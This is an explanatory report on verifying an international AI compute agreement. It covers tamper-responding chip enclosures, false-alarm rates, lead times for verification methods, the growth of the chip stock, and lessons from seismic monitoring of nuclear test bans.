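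Once the device detects an intruder, it can erase its keys, which protects its data and stops it from signing reports. If the device has to enforce limits on future work, it must also disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that overload the chip, one-time switches that stop it from working, or a reactive material that burns it. The switches would have to be part of the chip's original design, while capacitors could be retrofitted. A speaker at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented a self-destruct response for GPUs that uses commercially available products and called it immediately deployable.

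### What a certificate tells a verifier

Banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small, locked computers. Buyers look for certificates under FIPS 140, a US government standard whose latest version is FIPS 140-3, or under Common Criteria, an international scheme. FIPS 140 has four levels. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) explains that devices at the third level and above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets.

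Level 3 does not require elaborate protection. A level 3 module that Amazon uses has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. IBM's 4767 module, certified at level 4, has a security mesh along with voltage and temperature sensors. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with level 4 certificates, from IBM and Private Machines.

Nobody has publicly broken any of those four, but their makers publish little about how they work, so outsiders have had little to test. Older evidence is mixed. One researcher found that an earlier IBM module resisted physical attacks well, but Petrie and Aarne note that someone broke an older IBM module. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken such modules whenever they had got hold of them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module.

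A certificate shows that a product met a published list of requirements when a laboratory examined it. A state, by contrast, might own thousands of identical enclosures and could ruin dozens of them while learning how to break in. It could keep trying for years after the certification test ended, using its own chip laboratories, and would need only one method that the testers had missed. Petrie and Aarne warn that it might even have helped design the enclosure and left a subtle weakness in it.

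Level 4 is therefore sensible only as a minimum for an agreement. A verifier would also want a red team with the full design, plenty of samples and a budget closer to a state's than to a commercial tester's.

### From a bank's module to an AI server

Bank modules are much easier to enclose than AI servers because they produce less heat and exchange less data. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes one with a sealed lid, tamper switches and baffles behind the air vents to stop people from inserting objects. Entrust covers the core of a smaller module, the nShield Edge, in epoxy, according to its *Physical Security*. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which epoxy would trap.

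A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can contain the cooler too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path into the enclosure, with a radio sensor monitoring the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, the liquid could instead stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

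Cables also have to pass through the enclosure wall, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both cooling and fast connections between chips as obstacles. An interlock that encrypts outgoing data would stop anyone from reading it off the cable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) combines this kind of encryption with shielded racks and a guarded building, but the standard is meant to protect the owner's models rather than to keep the owner out.

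Repairs are another problem, because an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Many such faults can be fixed without replacing a chip, but not all. The table assumes that 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips at the example site fail permanently each year.

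| Chips per enclosure | Enclosures at the site | Enclosures with a failed chip after a year | Enclosures a state must open to free 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 8 (a server) | 12,500 | 8% | 1,250 |
| 72 (a rack) | 1,389 | 52% | 139 |

Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they need repairs more often, and a state gains more from each one it opens. Spare chips would reduce the need for repairs. If a rack could work with 70 of its 72 chips, about 96 per cent of racks would go a year without being opened. Petrie and Aarne expect spare chips to work better in Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the chips, than in Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the network around it.

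Cost also limits the design. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary conditions, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. An eight-chip H100 server costs about $250,000 at the price assumed earlier, so the enclosure and guarantee processor together could cost $2,500 to $5,000 in ordinary conditions, or $50,000 with high-level support. IBM's modules require intricate assembly and intensive quality control, so the lower budget may not be enough for something the size of a server.

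### Who has built one, and who has tested it?

The most detailed public test of a server-sized enclosure is the radio experiment by Staat and colleagues. They placed two antennas inside an ordinary Dell server and had a robot insert a 1 mm thick needle through holes in the lid. The server ran for ten days while its workload alternated between idle and full, which changed the processor's temperature by more than 20°C.

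They recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They then set the threshold so that no normal reading would count as an attack. With a professional measuring instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With cheap radio chips, which a real product would more likely use, it did so at 90 to 108. All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and protecting the rest would take more antennas.

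Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a similar system in a working desktop computer. They detected a thinner needle at all 250 positions using a very wide band of radio frequencies. A band that wide may conflict with radio regulations, but with a narrow one the system missed 77 per cent of insertions. Adding a panel that changes how radio waves reflect inside the case improved detection. At one frequency, the system with the panel missed between 36 and 70 per cent of insertions, depending on the panel's setting. The panel also makes the correct readings harder for an attacker to predict.

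These results are promising for a cheap sensor, but they come from overlapping teams, with three authors on both papers. Staat and colleagues leave third-party attacks on a complete system to future work. Neither experiment used an AI server, which produces much more heat and has heavier cabling.

TamperSec, a start-up founded by Jonathan Happel, is working on enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment notice, the company claims that its product prevents changes to AI chips even at the nanometre scale, but it doesn't mention an independent test. The jobs it advertised included designing sensor layers and networks of conductive traces, testing them under heat and electrical interference, and finding early customers for pilot projects. In its PL Network directory entry, another team says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum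 and elsewhere, but it gives no test results.

### A hundred false alarms a year

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare but don't set a figure. If 0.1 per cent of 100,000 enclosures triggered by mistake each year, they would disable about 100 working servers.

Operators could tolerate 100 false alarms a year. At the rate Meta experienced, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 54 times a day, so the false alarms would add less than two days' worth of ordinary interruptions. If each alarm destroyed an eight-chip server, the annual loss would be about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of what the servers cost.

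The political damage could be much greater, because a false alarm may look exactly like an attempt to cheat. Chance alone would make the yearly number of false alarms vary by about ten in either direction, so 20 deliberate openings might not stand out. The 160 chips in those 20 servers would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but a state could use the servers to practise tampering. Inspectors would therefore have to examine every enclosure that triggered, which is harder if the tamper response has burned the contents.

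Showing that a design achieves an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would also take a long time. As a rule of thumb, if no false alarms occur in *n* enclosure-years of testing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the annual rate is below 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate of 0.1 per cent would therefore take 3,000 enclosures running for a year without a false alarm. One server running for ten days provides only 0.027 enclosure-years, which is too little to rule out even 100 false alarms per server per year.

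A power cut that outlasted the batteries could trigger every enclosure at a site at once. Staat and colleagues treat even a temporary loss of power as a breach, because an intruder could have interfered with the sensor while it was off. A PUF cover would avoid this problem, but Petrie and Aarne note that generating its key might take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks. Since a rival might also use the hardware for sabotage, a state would have good reason to prefer enclosures that erase keys and wait for an inspector over ones that destroy its chips.

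### Holding alone or buying time

An enclosure has to resist tampering without the help of inspections if its chips are at a secret site, or if the state that owns them openly leaves the agreement and expels the inspectors. The state can then attack the enclosure without hiding its work. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts looking for a flaw and then exploiting it across the whole stock of chips. No public test suggests that an existing enclosure would survive this.

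With inspectors present, the enclosure only has to delay an intruder until somebody notices. If opening and reclosing a server takes eight hours, and someone checks the camera images every hour, the intruder will probably fail even with a perfect method. Wasil and colleagues list this kind of continuous monitoring as an option, with inspectors always on site to catch hardware tampering.

Even poor monitoring helps when a state has to open many enclosures. Suppose the cameras catch only one opening in 100, and a state wants to free 10,000 chips. If each enclosure holds an eight-chip server, the state has to open 1,250 of them, and its chance of never being caught is 0.99^1,250, or about four in a million. If each holds a 72-chip rack, it has to open only 139, and the chance rises to 25 per cent. This is a strong argument for smaller enclosures, despite the extra design work.

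The calculation assumes that each opening carries a separate risk of detection. A state that could feed false pictures to every camera would remove all of those risks at once, so the verifier also needs to examine some enclosures by hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that such inspections can only be so thorough. Seals also have weaknesses, and people have reportedly defeated some from the Cold War. Petrie and Aarne still think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

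An intruder who wants a model's weights may need to open only one enclosure, and cameras that catch one opening in 100 would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that each side guard what it cares about in the mutually trusted cluster. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while people the prover trusts would control an outer room, block stray signals and check everyone who leaves. A state laboratory would then have to get past the other side's guards to work on the enclosure.

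If a state did expel the inspectors, enclosures could still give the other parties more time to respond. Suppose the state already had a reliable way to open them, and 200 teams each opened one eight-chip server a day. Without enclosures, the site's 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. Opening the enclosures would add about a month, for a total of about 54 days, even if the state used each server as soon as it was open.

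## How long would each method take to become reliable?

An enclosure provides extra time after a breakdown only if someone has designed it, tested it and fitted it to the chips beforehand. Other verification methods also have lead times, and Scher and Thiergart published the most complete set of estimates in November 2024. The table ranks the main methods by how much work remained on them in late 2026.

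| Method | Standing | Published lead time | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable now | Under 1 year | The state picks and watches its own staff |
| Chip registries | Usable now | Under 1 year | Chips that owners never declare |
| Satellite images | Usable now | Under 1 year | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Monitored gates | Needs installing | Under 2 years | Data sent out by cable |
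| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs installing | 1–2 years | Training methods that exchange less data |
| Power and traffic signatures of approved jobs | Tested without an opponent | Under 2 years | A job disguised as an approved one |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but not built to resist states | 1–4 years | Physical attack by the chip's owner |
| Location checks by signal delay | On sale, but not built to resist states | 2–4 years | Theft of a chip's secret key |
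| Recomputation | Parts tested | 1–5 years | Dependence on a mutually trusted cluster |
| Tamper-responding chips | Early prototypes | 1–5 years | No public test against a state laboratory |
| Mutually trusted cluster | On paper | 1–6 years | Hidden functions in its chips |
| FlexHEG | On paper | 2–5 years | Needs a trusted processor and a strong enclosure |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled training steps | Research | About 3 years to a proof of concept | Work that the prover never reports |
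| Operation counters built into new chips | Research | 5.5–8 years | Older chips without counters |
| Chips that run only jobs signed by a verifier | Speculative if several states must sign | 2–5 years | A state that refuses to sign, or doesn't answer |
| Chips that refuse the operations used in training | Speculative | 2–15 years | Training and inference use similar mathematics |

Two of the lead times come from other sources. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated the lead time for zero-knowledge proofs. The range for operation counters is the sum of two figures from Aarne and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to do the development, then 4 more years until enough of the new chips are in use.

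Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to "design and implement" each measure, not how long it would take to make it reliable. A government could set up a chip registry within a year, but the registry would still omit undeclared chips, and further research on registries would not change that. The figures for the first few rows are therefore the time until a method starts to help, and an agreement would need other methods to cover what that method misses.

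The wide ranges further down mostly reflect uncertainty about whether today's chips are secure enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that confidential computing, chip identity and the trusted cluster could each require new AI chips. The lead time is near the bottom of the range if existing chips are good enough, but otherwise a manufacturer first has to design, make and sell a new generation. A serious attempt to break the security of today's chips would therefore narrow several of these ranges.

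The 2026 ranking in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives no new dates for most methods but puts them in a similar order. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade how close a technology is to a working product. Physical inspection is "currently deployable", chip registries and software location checks are "near-term", and FlexHEG and proofs of training still require research. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The paper calls building network limits into chips speculative, while Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take three to five years.

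### What the estimates take for granted

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which rest on what they call "very optimistic assumptions". They assume political will like that after 11 September 2001, so that money, permits and staff are no obstacle. For most mechanisms, the estimate is therefore mainly research time.

Their estimates are rough, and their own figures differ. They give one to three years for chip activity sensors in one list and one to two in another. For chips that can run models but not train them, they give one to four years in a list but at least two, "likely more", in the discussion, and mass production comes after that.

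They also rate the difficulty of each mechanism. FlexHEG, recomputation and the trusted cluster are rated "medium", which means that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve the necessary innovation in a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called that count optimistic. If a "medium" mechanism needed close to 200 person-years, it would occupy all 50 people for four years, and the table contains several mechanisms with that rating. The published lead times therefore apply to a field several times larger than the current one.

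In 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed which agreements states could verify, rather than how ready each method was. They judged that rules on data-centre computation were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. After the same five years of effort, limits on AI-enabled weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree, and a shared system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies was rated only a "maybe".

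They made the task deliberately hard by assuming four things:

- Developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers have to cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given number of chips produces ever more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail, so the checks must protect state secrets.

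A scheme that works under all four pessimistic assumptions should also work in better conditions. But the assumptions are pessimistic only about the problem, not about the effort that goes into solving it. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, most AI computation will remain unverifiable, and Scher and Thiergart agree. Both sets of estimates describe what could happen if powerful governments tried hard, so they are not independent evidence that verification will arrive on time.

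They differ more on devices installed outside the chip. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and deploy these in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for adding a secure processor and an enclosure to existing chips. Part of the gap arises because a device that only hashes network traffic is much simpler than a sealed enclosure. But Harack and colleagues also acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying network devices at scale. The longer estimate seems safer for planning.

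Very little of the five years' work seems to have been done. IFP found in August 2026 that no AI verification technology was mature and that most of the promising ones had not yet become working prototypes. Commercial demand has advanced a few technologies, such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which has expanded from single chips to whole racks. But nobody buys mutually trusted clusters, so the market isn't advancing them. If the serious effort began in January 2027, the five years would end in January 2032, and each year of delay would make that date a year later.

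### The problems still on the list

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed research and infrastructure challenges. The list gives no dates, but it shows what work would be needed to make the methods reliable.

- **Security features in chips.** Researchers need a way to establish what code a chip ran and where it kept models and data, even when the owner has disguised them. They also need to check a scanned chip layout against its design code, and to develop open, heavily vetted designs for the security features. Chipmakers then have to adopt those designs.
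- **Network taps.** Somebody has to show from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. The taps themselves need designing or choosing, and the mutually trusted clusters have yet to be built.
- **Analog sensors.** Verifiers need tests for code and data written to fool a re-run, and a way to predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw. They also need suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures.
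- **All three layers.** The work needs funding, pilot programmes and red teams.

The list leaves out whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, partly because the research was unclassified. Those methods may also have problems to solve.

Some of the items have progressed since 2025. Cankaya's exact re-runs of inference help with checking declared jobs, and Kimpson and colleagues measured how much work can go undetected in a power record. Both results only partly solve the problems they address, since the first covers small models and the second found large gaps.

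Other items depend more on consent than on research. A verifier can't use an open security design until a chipmaker builds it into a leading chip, and Harack and colleagues note that new features might require the active participation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. More researchers would not shorten the negotiations with those companies. Harack and colleagues also add two further projects: verifying data centres built in containers, which an army could move to an undisclosed place, and having rival states manufacture chips together, perhaps in older factories.

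Some methods also depend on several items on the list and can't be ready before all of them are. If the taps took one year and the trusted cluster six, the network-tap layer would take at least six. Even when lead times are similar, a system tends to be ready later than its individual parts, so a government that read the lead times one row at a time would be too optimistic about the whole system. For example, if recomputation needs taps, a cluster and reliable re-running software, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being ready within three years, the probability that all three are ready by then is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

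### Which steps can overlap?

The lead time for a device fitted to existing servers consists of design, a pilot, red-teaming, manufacture and installation. If these stages take 12, 6, 6, 10 and 10 months and run one after another, the total is 44 months.

A red team can start before the product is finished, attacking individual parts from the sixth month of design and the complete device during the pilot, which ends in month 18. If the designers need two months to fix what the team finds, the factory starts in month 20 and finishes in month 30. Installers can begin when the first devices arrive and finish two months after the last one leaves the factory, so the total falls to 32 months. These durations are illustrative, but the result is within the one to three years that Scher and Thiergart give for a retrofit.

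States in a hurry could also start manufacturing in month 12, before the red team has tried the complete device. If the design passes the red team's tests, installation ends in month 24. If the red team finds a flaw in the hardware, the states have to scrap the devices they have made. At $2,500 to $5,000 for each of the 12,500 servers at the example site, the loss would be $31 million to $63 million, or 1 to 2 per cent of the price of the servers. This looks like a risk worth taking for a government that fears a catastrophe. The greater danger is that officials who have already installed thousands of devices will be slow to admit a flaw.

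The risk is much greater for new AI chips, because engineers have to finalise the design before manufacturing starts and nobody can repair the permanent circuits of a finished chip. Correcting a flaw could mean waiting years for another generation of chips. This favours putting as much of the checking as possible into software or a separate, replaceable device.

Pilots may take longer than the example allows. IFP expects that a complete verifiable data centre will need a series of pilot projects rather than one. It also calls access to hardware a major bottleneck, because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-sized system more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. Shared test equipment would let several teams build and attack designs at the same time, which would reduce the total time even though each step would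 take as long as before. Red-teaming also has no natural end. IFP compares verification to ordinary software, whose developers have to keep responding to new attacks.

Installation time depends on the number of AI chips in the world, which has grown since the estimates appeared. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote of "low-millions" of high-performance AI chips and thought that mass-producing sensors for them could take many months or a couple of years. Epoch AI's count, cited earlier, is 20.2 million, or about 2.5 million servers at eight chips each. If 1,000 teams each fitted devices to ten servers a day, they would need about 250 working days, or a year, provided that they could find every server and every owner let them in.

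### New chips arrive, but old ones stay

Building verification into new chips avoids retrofitting, but it does not cover chips already sold. How much that matters depends on whether one measures their share of compute or their number.

Suppose that the world's total compute grows by a factor *g* each year and that nobody retires a chip. If the total is 1 when the first verifiable chips appear, it is *g*^*t* after *t* years. The old chips still supply 1 of that, so the new chips' share is

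1 − 1/*g*^*t* = 1 − *g*^(−*t*).

If total compute doubles each year, chips added from now on will provide 50 per cent of it after one year, 75 per cent after two and 94 per cent after four.

Doubling each year is a rough guess at the current rate. If "low-millions" in late 2024 meant three to five million chips, the number grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 a year to reach 20.2 million about two years later. The two counts may define a chip differently. Newer chips also do more work each, so compute could be growing faster than the number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a better-known figure, a doubling every six months, for the compute used to train frontier systems. That rate would put the new chips' share at 94 per cent after two years, but the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips by using a larger share of it.

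| Yearly growth in total compute | New chips' share after 2 years | Time until new chips hold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 31% | 12.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 56% | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 75% | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 89% | 2.1 years |

The slow-growth row matters because an agreement might restrict chip production to slow AI down. That would also slow the spread of verifiable hardware, unless states retired old chips at the same time.

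Even if new chips supplied 94 per cent of the world's compute, the old ones would still exist and could be used to break the agreement. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations in under eight months. These chips make up about 0.05 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. After four years of annual doubling, they would supply around 0.003 per cent of the world's compute, assuming every chip in the count is as fast as an H100. New chips would make most AI work verifiable, but states would still have to find, retrofit or destroy the old ones.

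Scher and Thiergart listed tracking existing chips among the measures that need an early start, although a registry takes less than a year to set up. Chips change hands, and a sales record from last year is easier to follow than one from five years ago. They suggested closely following the resale of H100s throughout 2025. They also listed tracking the supply chain and protecting model weights from theft. Once a model's weights have spread, monitoring every use of the model becomes much harder.

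The chip industry sets a second deadline, because rules on hardware are practical while only a few companies make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this window is narrowing and may last about as long as the mechanisms take to develop and spread. If new manufacturers appear before the mechanisms are widespread, some of the new chips may also lack verification features.

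### Ready before automated AI research?

Many supporters of an agreement want one before AI systems can do most AI research themselves, because progress might speed up after that. Forecasts of when AI will reach that point vary. According to IFP, statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic point to full automation by 2028. In a simple forecast model by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, AI does over 99 per cent of the tasks in AI research and development by 2032.

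With a serious start in January 2027, the published ranges give these dates:

| Approach | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of chips | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| New, more secure chips, including their spread | January 2029 | January 2032 |
| Rules on data-centre computation as a whole | – | January 2032 |
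| Operation counters built into new chips | July 2032 | January 2035 |

If the company leaders are right, an agreement would have to begin with registries, inspectors, monitored gates and perhaps slow links. A retrofit might be ready in time if nearly everything went well. Most of the methods in the table could be ready by METR's date, but only if governments start now and make the effort assumed in the estimates. Operation counters would not be ready even by then, unless Scher and Thiergart are right that more secure chips could be designed and widespread within two to five years.

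The dates for automation are at least as uncertain as the lead times. IFP notes that full automation might only keep AI progress at its present rate, and that Epoch AI's testing showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Slower progress would give verification more time. Automation could also shorten the design stage by helping engineers write and check software, though it would help factories and installers less. It would also help attackers. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that withstand a highly capable AI working for the other side.

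States could instead agree to pause early, rely on inspectors, and use the pause to finish the better tools. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* why this would not give them unlimited time. If the supply of compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still, a secret project can catch up sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. For example, if total compute doubles each year and a state can always hide the same share of it, a secret run that would take eight months at the start of the pause would take two months by the end of the second year.

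Gan models how long cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides. Verified safety research, matched by both countries, extends this period to month 25.5 of the agreement, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they are close to the 32 months of the retrofit schedule above. A pause that began before anyone had designed the retrofit could end just as the last devices were being installed.

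## What did nuclear test monitoring show about long research lead times?

The lead times for AI verification are forecasts, but nuclear test monitoring has a full history to examine. Scientists first met in 1958 to work out how to check a ban on tests, and states adopted a comprehensive ban in 1996. Research explains only about the first decade of those 38 years. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. (CTBT stands for Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.)

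### One explosion to learn from

In July 1958 experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva. They agreed that tests in the atmosphere and the ocean were easy to detect. Underground tests were much harder, and the experts had data from only one, an American explosion called Rainier, which released 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves as large as those from the Rainier nuclear test. The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. But the first movement is often too faint to detect above background noise.

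The experts recommended a British plan for about 170 land stations. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 unidentified events a year for inspectors to visit. Less than five months later, American negotiators announced that new tests in Nevada had raised the 5-kiloton threshold to about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a form of evasion called decoupling, might weaken its signal by a factor of 300.

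In March 1959 an American panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner proposed spending about $18 million a year on better seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Until then, the United States had spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The Department of Defense began the programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the programme spent $202 million (not adjusted for inflation) on seismology before 1970. Its yearly budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

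Part of Vela's money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments. Before that, seismologists worked mostly from paper records that rarely left the institution that made them. Other projects went less well. Vela's planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to prepare one cavity for a decoupling test, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it. The delay was at least a hint that a state would also find decoupling difficult, especially if it had to dig in secret.

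### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The method that finally worked compares two kinds of seismic waves: body waves, which travel deep inside the Earth, and surface waves, which travel along its surface. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake with body waves of the same size. For one American test in the Aleutian Islands, seismologists measured a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, compared with about 6.1 expected for such an earthquake. Each whole step in magnitude is a tenfold change in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller. The difference is usually smaller, about sixfold in Nevada.

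With the new network, seismologists could routinely apply this test to events of magnitude 4.5 and above. They did not need the test for about 90 per cent of these events, which they could rule out as explosions because the source was more than 30 km deep or well out to sea. But the first important results appeared only in 1963, too late to influence that year's negotiations.

Estimating the size of an explosion was a separate problem. Seismologists use a formula of the form

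*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. The numbers depend heavily on the rock. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets them through. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the formulas that Richards and Zavales collect show how little anyone knew about what that meant.

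| Formula | *a* | *b* | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate, 1960 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981 | 3.92 | 0.81 | About 10 kilotons |
| Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.5 kilotons |

The limit would have stopped almost all tests above 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, but American officials thought it would allow Soviet tests of up to 19 kilotons.

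Overall, the thresholds fell like this:

| Date | System | What it could identify or detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations, by a Western estimate | 90% of events of 20 kilotons or more |
| 1958 | The planned 170 stations | 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |
| 1959 | The same plan, after the Nevada tests | 90% of events of about 20 kilotons or more |
| Late 1960s | Worldwide network and surface waves | Magnitude 4.5, or about 5 kilotons in Nevada and 1 in Kazakhstan |
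| 2026 | The 1996 treaty's network | About 0.5 kilotons |

Nobody built the network planned in 1958. Richards and Zavales estimate from the performance of later networks that it would have worked down to about magnitude 3, far better than its designers expected.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators still had to decide how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. Vela research then showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100 as previously estimated. Only 10 to 15 of them would be hard to identify. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections by late 1962 and to seven by February 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dropped his absolute opposition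 to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, as the Arms Control Association recounts, but he would accept no more than two or three.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that 12 earthquakes a year look suspicious, the Soviet Union adds one secret test, and inspectors choose which of the 13 events to visit at random. If they always recognise a test site, three inspections have a 23 per cent chance of exposing the test, and seven have a 54 per cent chance. If the Soviet Union needs four tests that year to develop a weapon, the chances of exposing at least one rise to 61 and 93 per cent.

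Seismologists could provide the figure of 12 earthquakes, but whether a 61 per cent chance of catching a cheat was enough depended on how much four secret tests would be worth and how badly the Soviet Union would suffer if caught. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both governments' inspection numbers political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. A compromise on five might not have saved the comprehensive ban either, because it probably lacked the two-thirds support in the Senate that a treaty needs.

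Politics had also influenced the science. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a meeting in late 1959 where American and Soviet scientists argued over the same recordings. The Soviets left out stations at distances where signals are unusually weak, while the Americans kept them. As a result, the Americans calculated a magnitude of 3.65 for a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets calculated 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year that could be confused with an explosion, and the Soviets expected 3,000. The Nevada formula of 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two.

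The two governments reached agreement in July 1963 by leaving out underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for inspections, and the negotiators finished in 12 days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and contained no verification measures.

### Twenty years of rehearsals

Work on an international monitoring system resumed in the 1970s. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) credits this to two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who had concluded that occasional expert meetings would never produce a working system. On 22 July 1976 the United Nations' disarmament negotiating forum in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War.

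The group ran three large tests, using mostly natural earthquakes.

- In 1984 stations sent short summaries of their readings, such as arrival times and amplitudes, mainly over the network that weather services used.
- In 1991 they also sent full recordings, about 3.1 megabytes a day, to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype centre in Arlington processed data around the clock. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre catalogued 99,212 events.

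Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994 and ended with a treaty in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. It also detects sound waves in the air and oceans and samples the air for radioactive material. The group's third test kept running until the treaty's data centre in Vienna could take over, and engineers finished transferring the software in early 2002.

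### Did research or politics decide the date?

Research affected what governments were willing to negotiate. Washington asked for fewer inspections as Vela's earthquake counts came down. The Seismological Society of America credits Vela with the technical basis for every American negotiation on test bans. Ringdal (1996), the expert group's former scientific secretary, judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the new treaty's four technologies, largely because of the group's work. Both sources come from the profession that did the research, but the dates support their claims. Without a tested system, the negotiators who started in 1994 would have had to design one during the talks or sign a treaty without one.

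The evidence that politics decided the timing is stronger. If monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s, seismology cannot explain why the treaty came almost 30 years later. The 1963 treaty also supports this view, because the United States accepted it despite an American panel's warning that tests in space would be difficult to detect, but refused to accept similar doubt about underground tests.

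The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that American officials considered limits of 75, 100 and 150 kilotons, all of which foreign stations could easily monitor. They think the highest limit was probably chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least.

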